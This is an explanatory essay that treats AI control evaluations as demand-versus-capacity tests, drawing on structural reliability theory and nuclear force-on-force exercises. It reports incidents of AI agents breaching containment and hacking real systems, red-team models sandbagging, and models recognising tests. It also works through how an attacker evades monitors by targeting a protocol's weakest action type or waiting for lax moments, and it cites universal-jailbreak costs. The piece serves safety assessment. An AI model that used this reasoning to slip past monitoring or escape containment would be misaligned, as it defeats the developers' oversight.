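# AI control evaluations as demand-versus-capacity tests of safety protocols

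## What an AI control evaluation tests, and what engineers mean by a margin

An AI control evaluation tests whether a set of safeguards would prevent harm if the AI model they constrain were trying to cause it. Developers want capable models to do work such as writing code or running experiments on the company's computers, which requires access that a hostile model could misuse. The testers therefore assume the model is hostile, have an attacker try to defeat the safeguards under controlled conditions, and measure how often the attack succeeds.

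A developer that has run such a test will probably want to claim that its safeguards are stronger than the worst attack they will meet by a stated amount, which is more useful than claiming only that they held. Structural engineers call that amount a margin, and they have spent about a century working out when such a claim is meaningful. The form of their reasoning carries over to AI fairly well, but the numbers are harder to get. An engineer can measure wind and traffic, whereas the load in a control evaluation is an opponent that the testers supply themselves.

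### The model, the protocol and the red team

The *untrusted model* is the model that the developer oversees because it might act against the developer. The label means that the developer lacks the evidence to rule this out, and doesn't imply any finding against the model.

The *protocol* consists of the monitoring, auditing, and restrictions on what that model can reach, along with the people who respond when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly describes control as tools for making a system behave as desired after its developers have built it, often through feedback loops of monitoring and intervention.

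Monitoring means watching actions as they happen, so that someone can still step in, while auditing means checking a selection of them afterwards. Monitoring has to be fast and use few enough resources to run on every action. An audit can take longer over each case, but it can only prevent harm that hasn't happened by the time of the audit.

OpenAI put a large protocol of this sort around its models in the summer of 2026. That July, a group of its agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers now inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a small unit of text) it produces. They pass doubtful cases to automated investigators, which examine the tool actions, the available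 reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

A safety protocol includes the people who respond to alerts and the time they take, as well as the software. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that in September a model in training reached the live internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later. Whether 18 minutes is quick enough depends on how much damage the model could have done in that time, which no study of the monitoring alone can determine.

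After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own runs and found incidents that nobody had noticed. The earliest was detected about five months after it happened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Reviewing runs after the fact requires records that the model could not have altered. For this reason, OpenAI recommended tamper-proof storage of agents' transcripts in guidelines of September 2026, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

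The *red team* is the people and models that play the hostile side in the test. They receive a harmful goal and try to reach it before the protocol stops them. In engineering terms, a control evaluation compares the *demand*, which is the red team's attack, with the protocol's *capacity*, which is the greatest demand it withstands.

### Why the testers assume hostile intent

A developer could instead leave the model alone and count how often it misbehaves. Anthropic's review provides such a count. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that a model hacked a real company in three of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000.

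The figure tells an assessor little about any protocol. These were cybersecurity exercises in which the models had instructions to attack practice targets, and through a miscommunication the supposedly isolated environment had open access to the internet. More generally, the rate of harm that a developer observes is a product of two quantities:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

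Suppose one model attempts harm once in 1,000 runs, under a protocol that stops 98% of attempts. Harm then occurs once in 50,000 runs. A second model attempts harm once in 50,000 runs, under a protocol that stops nothing, so harm occurs at the same rate. If both are replaced with a model that attempts harm in every run, and its attacks are no better than the earlier ones, harm occurs in one run in 50 under the first protocol and in every run under the second. The original harm rates did not reveal this difference because they were equal. A control evaluation has the model attempt harm in every run, to estimate directly what share of attempts the protocol stops.

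Setting it to one would be needlessly harsh if developers could measure the first quantity well, but at present they have trouble doing so. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that models more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment than they did a year earlier, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* likewise treats this ability, known as evaluation awareness, as a reason to trust test results less. If a model behaves well partly because it has recognised a test, a count of its good behaviour describes only how it behaves under observation, and it could behave very differently elsewhere.

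Control evaluations only partly avoid this problem. If the red team includes models, those models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The attack is then weaker than it should be, and the margin looks larger than it is. Because testers assume the untrusted model is hostile, they do not need to trust it to behave well, but they still have to trust the red team to make a full effort.

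Another objection, made on principle by thezvi, is that the failure that matters in the 2026 incidents is one of alignment, that is, of getting a model to do what its developers intend. On this view, a model fails when it tries to attack a target that it should know is real, whether or not the attempt succeeds. That seems right as a judgement on the model, but it doesn't settle whether to run the model tomorrow, while its alignment is still in doubt. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it depends heavily on security and isolation during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

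A control evaluation assumes that the untrusted model will attack, so a protocol's failure does not show that the model would ever do so. An assessor who wants the overall chance of harm must still estimate P(attempt) or else accept the result as a worst case.

Hostile instructions alone do not make a test a control evaluation either. In 2025, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, explicitly told OpenAI's o3 model to sabotage another AI system. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*, the aim was to learn whether o3 could technically carry out such instructions. Apollo concluded that it could, and that it did not pursue harmful goals on its own. This result is evidence about demand, but it does not show what a given set of safeguards would have caught.

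In later work for OpenAI, Apollo will examine both whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The second question is close to what a control evaluation tests, and its answer depends on the skill of the model that is hiding its actions.

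### Developers now test their own containment

OpenAI's November post shows this comparison in regular use. Teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or communicate with agents the system should isolate them from, to test whether containment holds against models of that capability. An earlier OpenAI post, quoted in EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, had already made the hostile-intent assumption a design requirement by stating that the boundary around an agent must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

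According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the red-teaming agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, and OpenAI then applied fixes and tighter restrictions. Because these agents have shown they can find real faults, a clean result from them would be stronger evidence than one from a team with no such record. But the fixes also changed the system, so the earlier attacks don't measure its current capacity.

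In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents in the campaign found no route to the internet that they could "easily" exploit while concealing their activity from the monitors. The campaign tested the protocol as a whole, since a route counted only if the monitors would miss its use. But the finding does not give a margin, because "easily" has no unit. Readers cannot tell whether a route that took ten times the effort would be far beyond the next model or well within its reach.

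The choice of attacker matters as much. OpenAI drew its red team from its most cyber-capable models. If the contained model is newer and still in training, it may become more capable than they are. The September guidelines partly address this by recommending, subject to a safety analysis, attacks that use *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The attacker and the contained model are then nearly the same system, though they may still differ in what each has had time to learn about the defence and in how hard each tries.

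These tests now influence decisions. OpenAI says it uses safety cases to decide whether training can proceed, and that red-teaming with large amounts of computing power forms part of them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The company has also called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

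### Capacity, demand and the limit state

Structural engineers start from the same comparison. Let C stand for capacity and D for demand, in the same unit. For a beam, C might be the largest load it can carry and D the largest load that traffic will put on it. The margin is

M = C − D

The beam is safe while M is positive and fails when M falls to zero or below. The boundary, C − D = 0, is the *limit state*. *Reliability Analysis Principles*, an annex from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), defines limit states as the boundaries between a structure's acceptable and unacceptable states, and distinguishes two categories. Ultimate limit states concern the greatest load a structure can carry, while serviceability limit states concern normal use. For example, a floor may sag too much to work on even though it is in no danger of collapse.

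Both limit states have counterparts in AI control. The ultimate limit state is reached when the untrusted model causes serious harm despite the protocol. The serviceability limit state is reached when the protocol raises so many false alarms or costs so much that the work stops. A developer could make the first kind of failure very unlikely by pausing the model at every alert, but the model might then be useless.

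Engineers can also express the margin as a ratio, the *safety factor* C/D. A factor of 2 means the structure can carry twice the load it has to bear. The ratio is older than the probabilistic theory. Der Kiureghian writes in *Structural and System Reliability* that engineers at first set the factor purely by judgement, without explicitly considering how much capacity and demand vary. Max Mayer proposed using probability in 1926, and Alfred Freudenthal and Alfred Pugsley developed the idea over the following decades.

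Both C and D vary. Beams from the same mill differ in strength, and storms differ in severity. A protocol's capacity may likewise depend on the task and on who is on duty, and some attack attempts turn out better than others. Engineers therefore treat C and D as random variables, each with a mean (μ) and a standard deviation (σ), the usual measure of scatter. M is then also a random variable, and the probability of failure is the probability that M is zero or less.

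If C and D are independent and follow the normal distribution, the bell curve, the calculation is short. The mean of M is μ_C − μ_D. Variances add, so the standard deviation of M is √(σ_C² + σ_D²). The *reliability index*, written β, is the first divided by the second:

β = (μ_C − μ_D) / √(σ_C² + σ_D²)

The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. The failure probability is P_F = Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An index of 2.33 corresponds to a failure probability of one in 100, 3.09 to one in 1,000 and 3.71 to one in 10,000. These values come from *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), a set of Duke University course notes. The notes define the gap as D − C rather than C − D, so positive values mean failure, but the index is the same.

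### Equal safety factors, unequal risk

Suppose a protocol has a mean capacity of 10 and a mean demand of 6, measured in the same unit. The safety factor, based on the means, is 10/6, or 1.67. If capacity and demand each have a standard deviation of 1, then β = 4/√2 = 2.83, and the failure probability is about 0.0023, or one in 430.

If the scatter doubles, so that each standard deviation is 2, the means and the safety factor of 1.67 stay the same. But β falls to 4/√8 = 1.41, and the failure probability rises to about 0.079, or one in 13. This is more than 30 times the failure probability of the protocol with less scatter.

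| Mean capacity | Mean demand | Standard deviation of each | Safety factor | Reliability index | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.83 | 0.0023 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 0.079 |

A ratio is therefore not a safety claim unless its uncertainty is stated. Someone told only that a protocol is "1.67 times as strong as the attack" cannot tell whether to expect it to fail once in 430 attacks or once in 13.

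In the last row of the table, the scatter is as small as in the first row, but the mean demand is 8. Suppose that the testers measured 6 because their red team was weaker than the model it stood in for. They would report a factor of 1.67 and a failure probability of 0.0023, but the true probability would be 0.079, the same as when both standard deviations were doubled. More runs with the same red team would estimate the wrong mean more precisely without correcting the error.

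Structural engineers account for errors of this sort with a model-uncertainty variable, which, as JCSS explains, is the actual value of a quantity divided by the value their calculation predicted. They estimate it by comparing predictions with experiments. The counterpart for a control evaluation would be the strength of the real model's attack divided by the strength of the red team's. In the last row that ratio is 8/6, or 1.33. An engineer can check a prediction by loading a spare beam until it breaks, but a tester has no such direct check, because the real attack is an event that everyone hopes will never happen.

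A small increase in demand can also require a large improvement in capacity. An exercise in the Duke notes supposes that mean demand rises by 10% and its variability by 20%, and asks how the scatter in capacity must change to keep the same reliability with the same mean capacity. For the first protocol, mean demand would rise to 6.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2. To hold β at 2.83, the standard deviation of capacity would have to fall from 1 to about 0.07. Hardly any defence that relies on human responders could be that consistent, so in practice the developer would have to raise the mean capacity. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it wants its safeguards to scale with the capability of its models, and this example suggests that a margin can disappear quickly if they do not.

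The calculation also assumed that capacity and demand are independent, and there is some reason to doubt this when the opponent is intelligent. Unlike snow, which falls on a roof regardless of its strength, an attacker that studies a protocol will concentrate its effort where the protocol is weak, so high demand and low capacity tend to coincide. If the correlation between C and D in the first protocol were −0.5 instead of zero, the standard deviation of M would rise from √2 to √3, and the failure probability from 0.0023 to about 0.010.

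Dependence matters still more where a protocol has several layers. OpenAI arranges its protections in four layers, so that if one fails the others can prevent harm or raise an alert. This resembles what JCSS calls a parallel system, which fails only when all its components have failed. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but one in ten if a single weakness caused all their misses. A control evaluation that attacks the layers together can show which figure is closer to the truth, provided the red team is good enough to look for a shared weakness.

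The failure probability also depends on the shape of the distributions. JCSS warns that results can be very sensitive to the tail, the region of rare and extreme values. If capacity and demand in the first protocol follow log-normal distributions, which are skewed towards high values, with the same means and standard deviations, the failure probability is about 0.0036 instead of 0.0023. For the second protocol, the same change has almost no effect (0.076 instead of 0.079). The choice of distribution matters more as the claimed probability gets smaller, which is also where data are usually scarcest. When several distributions fit the data equally well, JCSS recommends the one that gives the lowest reliability. For loads, this is the one with the most weight on extreme values, and a cautious tester would make the same choice for the strength of attacks.

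Uncertainty about an opponent comes mostly from lack of knowledge rather than chance. Der Kiureghian notes that engineers often separate these two kinds of uncertainty, but he does not consider the distinction sharp and combines both in a single probability. In his example, an engineer who needs the depth of bedrock under a site but cannot drill there estimates it from nearby boreholes. The resulting probability is the engineer's degree of belief, and its quality depends on the data and the model used to produce it. A tester who infers the strength of an untrusted model from the performance of other models is in much the same position. The tester can still state a probability, but readers need to see which models' results it is based on.

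### The four things a margin needs

Any margin, for a beam or for a protocol, needs a failure event, a common unit, an estimate of uncertainty and a target.

The definition of the failure event has to specify what counts as crossing the limit state, and over what period. JCSS lists choosing a time reference as the second step of a reliability analysis, directly after choosing the limit state, and notes that for variable loads the quantity of interest is often the largest load in the whole period. The first protocol above fails once in 430 attacks. Over 100 attacks, the chance of at least one failure would be about 21% if the attacks were independent. A failure probability of 0.0023 is therefore incomplete without a unit, such as per attack or per year.

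Engineers can calculate a beam's margin by subtracting its load from its strength because both are forces, measured in the same unit. In a control evaluation, a monitor's detection rate is a percentage, while an attacker's skill might be measured by the length of the tasks it can complete, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Testers can't calculate a margin until they find a scale that measures both the attack and the defence.

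The estimate of uncertainty must cover both the scatter between trials and the possible gap between the red team and the real model. More trials let the testers measure the scatter more precisely, but they reduce neither the scatter nor the gap. The estimate also depends on which opponent the testers assume. Nuclear security uses a *design basis threat* to specify this, a written description of the adversary that a defence must withstand.

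The target is the level of reliability considered enough. AI developers have tended to put it in words. OpenAI's November post describes evaluating whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access, and under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* an internal group of company leaders recommends the level and type of safeguards. Structural engineers can set a minimum value of β. The Duke notes show one way to choose it, which is to minimize the sum of the cost of building the structure and the cost of failure multiplied by its probability. With a target of one failure in 1,000, the protocol with the smaller scatter would need a mean capacity of about 10.4, so its actual mean of 10 falls just short. The protocol with the larger scatter would need about 14.7, a safety factor of nearly 2.5.

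## Choosing the failure to be prevented and the unit of the margin

Before testers can measure a margin, they have to decide which failure the protocol is supposed to prevent. "Harm" is too vague, because an attack has several stages. The untrusted model attempts something harmful, the monitor notices or doesn't, and the staff step in soon enough or too late. Testers could count failures at any of these stages, and the total from the same runs would depend on which stage they chose.

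### One test, four results

Suppose a red team attacks a protocol in 200 runs, and the developer will accept failure in at most 5% of them. The monitor flags 192 attempts and misses 8. Staff stop 172 of the flagged attempts but reach the other 20 too late. Of the 8 missed attempts, 5 succeed and 3 fail because the attacker makes a mistake.

| Event that counts as failure | Runs | Share | Result at a 5% limit |
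|---|---|---|---|
| The model attempts harm | 200 | 100% | Fail |
| The monitor misses the attempt | 8 | 4% | Pass |
| The monitor flags it, but staff respond too late | 20 | 10% | Fail |
| The model completes the harm | 25 | 12.5% | Fail |

The first row is useless for judging a protocol because the red team attacks in every run by design. Using the second row, the developer could truthfully announce a pass and a 96% detection rate even though one attack in eight did its damage.

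Late responses are a poor event to base a decision on. If the monitor got worse and missed those 20 attacks altogether, the number of late responses would fall to zero, but there would still be 25 harmful outcomes. The late count is still useful for diagnosis because it shows that this protocol's main problem is slow response rather than poor detection.

The event to prevent is usually completed harm, but the tester has to define when harm is complete. If a model plants a fault in code that the developer won't release for a week, an audit on the third day is early enough. If the model is sending confidential data to an outside computer, a delay of one minute may be too long. A cautious tester might also count the three missed attempts that caused no harm, because a more careful attacker would not have made those mistakes.

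Physical security analysts call two of these stages *interruption* and *neutralization*. *Between detection and neutralization* (Adams, Snell and colleagues, 2005) explains that interruption means the responders hear of an attack in time to engage the attacker, and neutralization means they then defeat the attacker. A system's effectiveness depends on both. If alerts reach the staff in time in 95% of attacks, and the staff make the right decision in 90% of those cases, the protocol stops 85.5% of attacks, but a test that ended when the alert went out would give a figure of 95%.

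A developer can also define failure by the amount of harm. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the developer has to show that an AI assistant with its safeguards does not cause large-scale harm above a threshold *in expectation*, meaning on average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose 24 of the 25 completed attacks above cause $1,000 of harm each and the other causes $10 million. The expected harm is then about $50,000 per run, nearly all of it from one attack. This definition keeps trivial harms from dominating the result but makes it depend on the rarest outcomes, which are the hardest to estimate.

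### Units for the attack and the defence

The choice of event determines where the margin is zero. Four units could express how far away that point is.

| Unit | Demand | Capacity | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | Attempts the opponent will make | Attempts the protocol can face before the chance of failure exceeds the accepted level | Attempts to spare |
| Cost or effort | What the opponent can spend | Cost of the cheapest attack that works | The amount by which the opponent falls short |
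| Time | Time the attack needs to do harm | The quickest attack that the protocol can still stop | Time left when the response is complete |
| Capability gap | The opponent's score on a capability scale | The highest-scoring opponent that the protocol withstands | The points between them |

A success rate depends on both demand and capacity, so it doesn't measure either one separately. Converting it into attempts avoids this problem. Suppose the developer accepts a 10% chance of at least one failure, and attempts are independent. A protocol that fails in 1% of attempts can then face 10 of them, while one that fails in 5% can face only two. If the opponent will make four attempts, the first protocol has six to spare and the second is two short.

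The rate hides who made the attempts. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how badly this can mislead a defender, using invented data on two types of attack. Type A succeeded in 46% of attempts and type B in 11%, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. But skilled attackers had made nearly all the attempts at A, and unskilled ones nearly all those at B:

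| Attackers | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For both groups, B works about twice as often as A. If the defender's investment drives attackers from A to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. A control evaluation could produce the same reversal if its best red-team members all happened to work on one route, so evaluators should report a success rate for each route and each attacker.

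The rate also doesn't account for an opponent that waits for a good opportunity. Suppose a protocol's miss rate varies evenly between 0 and 20% with workload and staffing. A red team that attacks on a fixed schedule will succeed about 10% of the time. An opponent that can recognise the worst tenth of occasions, and attacks only then, will succeed about 19% of the time. Brown and Cox raise this objection to a formula used in US homeland security, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its probability of success and its consequences. The simpler product of P(attempt) and P(success, given an attempt) has the same problem. Its two factors are linked, because an opponent that waits makes fewer attempts and is more likely to succeed in each.

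### Cost

Computer security has long measured a system by its *work factor*, the computational effort needed to break it, assuming attackers know the design. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) applies this idea to language models by comparing attack strategies at equal attacker spend. Cost works well as a common unit because it can express both the attacker's budget and the price of the defence.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, published such prices in July 2026. It tested safeguards against misuse, which are meant to stop a person from getting dangerous help from a model, so the attacker was a person with software rather than an untrusted model. The failure event in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is the discovery of a *universal jailbreak*, a reusable method of getting past the safeguards that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.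 Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost at over $14,200.

Against an opponent with $1,000 to spend, Grok's margin would be −$942 and Gemini's −$722, while the other two models would each have a margin of at least $13,200. If the opponent had $20,000, Grok and Gemini would still fail, but this test does not show whether the other two would hold.

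The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on capacity. The search ended without a successful attack, so the true price is above that amount, subject to the statistical uncertainty in any count of failed attacks. Fable might break at $15,000 and Sol at $15 million, and the test would have produced the same result for both.

The bound also applies only to the attacker behind the headline prices, a low-effort one using FAR.AI's own toolkit, and FAR.AI deliberately left out some attacks. On some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A more skilled attacker might therefore break Fable or Sol for less than $14,200, and FAR.AI warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

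Because the prices differ by factors of a hundred or more, ratios suit them better than differences. For capacity and demand that follow log-normal distributions, the course notes from Duke University compute the reliability index from logarithms:

β = (μ_lnC − μ_lnD) / √(σ_lnC² + σ_lnD²)

Suppose the median price of an attack is $278, the median attacker has $100, and both have a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. Then β is ln(2.78)/√2, or 0.72, and the failure probability is about 0.24. About one contest in four therefore ends in a successful attack, even though the median attacker has little more than a third of the median price.

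A margin measured in cost doesn't show how effectively the attacker spends the money. *Risk Under Pressure* points to earlier benchmarking in which results depended strongly on attack configuration and search effort, even at a nominally fixed budget. A single figure can also leave out how many harmful requests the attacker gets fulfilled. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* plots that number against time spent for each red-team member. The developer then adjusts the curves for safeguards tested separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates a trend. If the first request was fulfilled after two hours and the tenth after fifty, the capacity would be two hours if one fulfilled request counts as a failure, or fifty if it takes ten.

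In a control evaluation, the opponent is an untrusted model working inside a company. It uses the company's own computers, so its scarcest resource may be the number of risky actions it can take before someone shuts it down, rather than money.

### Time

*Access Delay*, a chapter of *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, argues that an alarm is useful only if guards can interrupt the intruder before the intruder reaches the goal. Since guards can't stand beside every asset, the site needs barriers that slow the intruder down. *Intrusion Detection Misconception* (Betts, 1990) argues that detection devices don't provide protection by themselves. Its method is to find the response time, identify the layers of defence, establish how long each delays an intruder, and compare those delays with the response time.

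The scale runs backwards here, because a quicker attack is a stronger one. The margin is

M = time the attack still needs when monitoring first picks it up − time the response takes

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) allows 30 minutes for issuing an alert and 30 minutes for staff to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity, which gives a rough value for the second term. After a stop instruction, a "Control Room" system can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post.

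If every step takes its full allowance, the response takes 60 minutes and 35 seconds. An attack that needs two more hours leaves a margin of about 59 minutes. One that needs 45 minutes leaves a margin of about −16 minutes, even though the alert goes out 15 minutes before the harm. For the second attack, the protocol would pass a test that counted "alert issued before harm" as success but fail one that required "activity paused before harm".

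These are allowances, and OpenAI's staff have responded faster in at least one real incident. But the 30 minutes begin only when monitoring surfaces the activity. If monitoring surfaces a 100-minute attack after 50 minutes, the remaining 50 minutes aren't enough if staff use the full allowance. Staff can't respond to an attack that monitoring never surfaces, so a time margin is incomplete without the share of attacks that the monitor misses.

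### Capability gap

A developer planning its next model wants to know how much more capable that model can be before the present protocol fails. Of the four units, only a capability gap measures this directly. If a protocol has held against red teams scoring up to 155 on a capability index, and the untrusted model scores 150, the margin seems to be five points.

A general capability index may track attacking skill poorly, and a five-point gap near the top of its scale may not mean the same as one near the middle. Comparing only the two models' scores also leaves out everything besides the monitor's capability that affects the protocol's capacity, including what the untrusted model can access.

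Some evidence suggests that capability is a poor guide to defensive strength. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) reports that capability benchmark scores account for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes improvements in resistance to engineering investment rather than greater intelligence. His figure concerns models' own safeguards, and a monitor watching another model might behave differently, so measured contests between attackers and monitors would be more direct evidence.

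It seems sensible to measure the margin in whatever the opponent would run out of first. That may be money for a criminal buying access to a chatbot, but an untrusted model inside the developer's systems is more likely to run out of time or attempts. The capability gap can help estimate how both will change with the next model.

### A storm does not look for the weakest beam

Whichever unit the testers choose, demand depends on capacity, because an intelligent opponent aims at the weak point. When the developer repairs one weakness, the attack changes, so the margin may grow much less than it would against a fixed attack.

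Brown and Cox extend this to an attacker who learns what the defender expects. A defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, for which the defender may have prepared, and the bottom two, which probably won't work, and carries out the third, so the prediction fails because the attacker learned of it. Another attacker, unsure what will succeed, carries out the top-ranked attack because the experts ranked it first, so a random ranking would have predicted the attack just as well.

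Brown and Cox are answering Ezell and colleagues, who claimed that there is "no fundamental difference" between judging the probability of terrorism and that of natural hazards, because every probability is conditional on what the analyst currently knows. This is partly right, since a tester can always put a probability on what an opponent will do. Brown and Cox accept that an analyst could model what the attacker will learn, for example with a game tree, but they object to analysts who instead assign a fixed probability based on their own information. For a control evaluation, the mix of attacks seen against one version of a protocol is therefore not a safe prediction for the next version.

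Suppose there are ten kinds of harmful action. The protocol misses nine of them 1% of the time and the tenth 40% of the time. A red team that tries all ten equally often will measure an average miss rate of

(9 × 1% + 40%) / 10 = 4.9%

An opponent that knows about the tenth kind will use only that kind, which has a miss rate of 40%, about eight times the average. If the limit is 5%, the protocol passes on the average miss rate but fails badly on the 40% rate.

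The average can look even better if the testers sample actions as they occur in ordinary work. If the tenth kind makes up one action in 1,000, the average miss rate is 1.04%. Eliminating misses of the tenth kind would reduce the average by only 0.04 percentage points, while halving the miss rate for the other nine would reduce it by 0.5. A developer guided by the average would improve detection of the nine and neglect the one that gives the opponent its best chance.

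In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) find the same divergence in how best to spend a limited budget on defending several sites. If the threat is random, the defender should concentrate on the sites where spending has the greatest effect. If it is a strategic opponent, the defender should spread resources to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable site or sites. Neither solution matches the common practice of dividing the budget proportionally.

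### The worst case, and whether it is too pessimistic

The usual way to allow for such an opponent is to judge each protocol by the attack that does best against it, and then choose the protocol for which that result is least bad. Mathematicians call the result the *minimax* value. If L(d, a) is the expected loss when protocol d meets attack a, it is

min over d of max over a of L(d, a)

The protocol with one weak point has a worst-case miss rate of 40%. An alternative that misses each kind of action 6% of the time has a slightly higher average miss rate but a far lower worst case, so it is the minimax choice.

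One objection is that planning for a perfectly informed attacker is too pessimistic. Real attackers have limited knowledge, and one that has to find the weak point by trial and error may be caught on an early attempt. *Risk Under Pressure* notes that economic work on security describes attackers who weigh costs against benefits instead of pursuing the worst possible outcome. A developer who prepares for a perfectly informed attacker may spend heavily on defending against an attack that never comes, or give up useful work with the model.

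Another of Brown and Cox's examples can be used to put a price on this caution. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with 60%. Undefended, a success would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from B alone to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. Without further information the attacker will choose B, but research might first reveal which plans would work. Their figures give these expected deaths:

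| What the attacker can research | Defend B only | Defend both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans, using A if both would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The minimax choice is to defend both. If the attacker turns out to know nothing more than the defender, this results in an extra 60,000 expected deaths, so the objection that caution has a downside is correct. But defending only B could result in an extra 198,000 expected deaths if the attacker can research both plans.

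Brown and Cox propose taking the worst case over an *uncertainty set*, which contains only the possibilities consistent with what the defender knows, rather than over every imaginable opponent. A developer with good evidence that an opponent cannot learn something may exclude cases in which the opponent learns it.

The ten kinds of action show how strong that evidence would have to be. Let q be the probability that the opponent knows the weak kind, and suppose it otherwise chooses at random. Its chance of getting past the protocol is

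q × 40% + (1 − q) × 4.9%

The miss rate is 8.4% at q = 0.1 and about 22% at q = 0.5. To claim a miss rate below 10%, the developer would need to show that q is less than about 0.15. The developer might be able to show this for an outsider with no access to the company's systems, but doing so would be much harder for a model that had helped to write the monitoring code.

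## Specifying the opponent the protocol must withstand

A developer that wants to exclude some opponents from the worst case has to write down which ones remain. Operators of US nuclear power plants have worked from a written description of their opponent since the late 1970s, and their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has staged mock attacks based on it since 1991. Auditors have published what went wrong with those tests, so the tests are a useful precedent for AI control.

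### The design basis threat

The *design basis threat* is a written description of the attackers a nuclear plant must be ready for. It specifies their number, training, weapons, equipment and tactics. The details are secret, but the public version describes several well-trained and dedicated attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from a knowledgeable insider, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006).

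The design basis threat is less severe than the worst imaginable attack. GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) records that when the NRC revised it in April 2003, the commissioners called it the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law. It excludes attacks from the air. A 1967 rule, written with Cuba in mind, also excuses operators from defending against an "enemy of the United States". Defending against such threats is mainly the government's job.

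### How the mock attacks work

In a *force-on-force exercise*, a mock adversary force tries to reach a nuclear plant's vital equipment and simulate destroying it, while the plant's guards try to stop the attackers. NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains that the attackers train to NRC standards for fitness, tactics, planning and weapons. Each site has a force-on-force inspection every three years. While one set of guards takes part in the exercise, another protects the plant.

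An inspection has two stages, according to a 2026 NRC background paper. Inspectors first spend a week at the site studying the defences, running table-top drills and writing the attack scenarios. The attackers then have two weeks to plan and rehearse, during which the operator can object to anything it considers unrealistic or outside the design basis threat. The exercises take place in the second week on site, with laser equipment instead of gunfire. Military advisers help with the scenarios and independently assess how well the attackers performed.

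The NRC defines the failure event precisely. A *target set* is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose spent fuel. NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), in force since January 2026, sorts exercises into three outcomes:

- *Effective*: the defenders protected the selected target set.
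- *Ineffective*: the attackers destroyed or disabled every component of the target set, in simulation.
- *Indeterminate*: an anomaly badly skewed the result, or inspectors could not reliably establish it.

The NRC can judge an exercise indeterminate even if the guards won. If the guards stopped the attackers with practices that the site's strategy and training did not anticipate, the NRC doesn't credit the strategy with the win. A control evaluation could use the same rule. If an engineer notices the attack because they happened to open the right file, or the red team's software crashes halfway through, the result doesn't show that the protocol would stop the next attempt.

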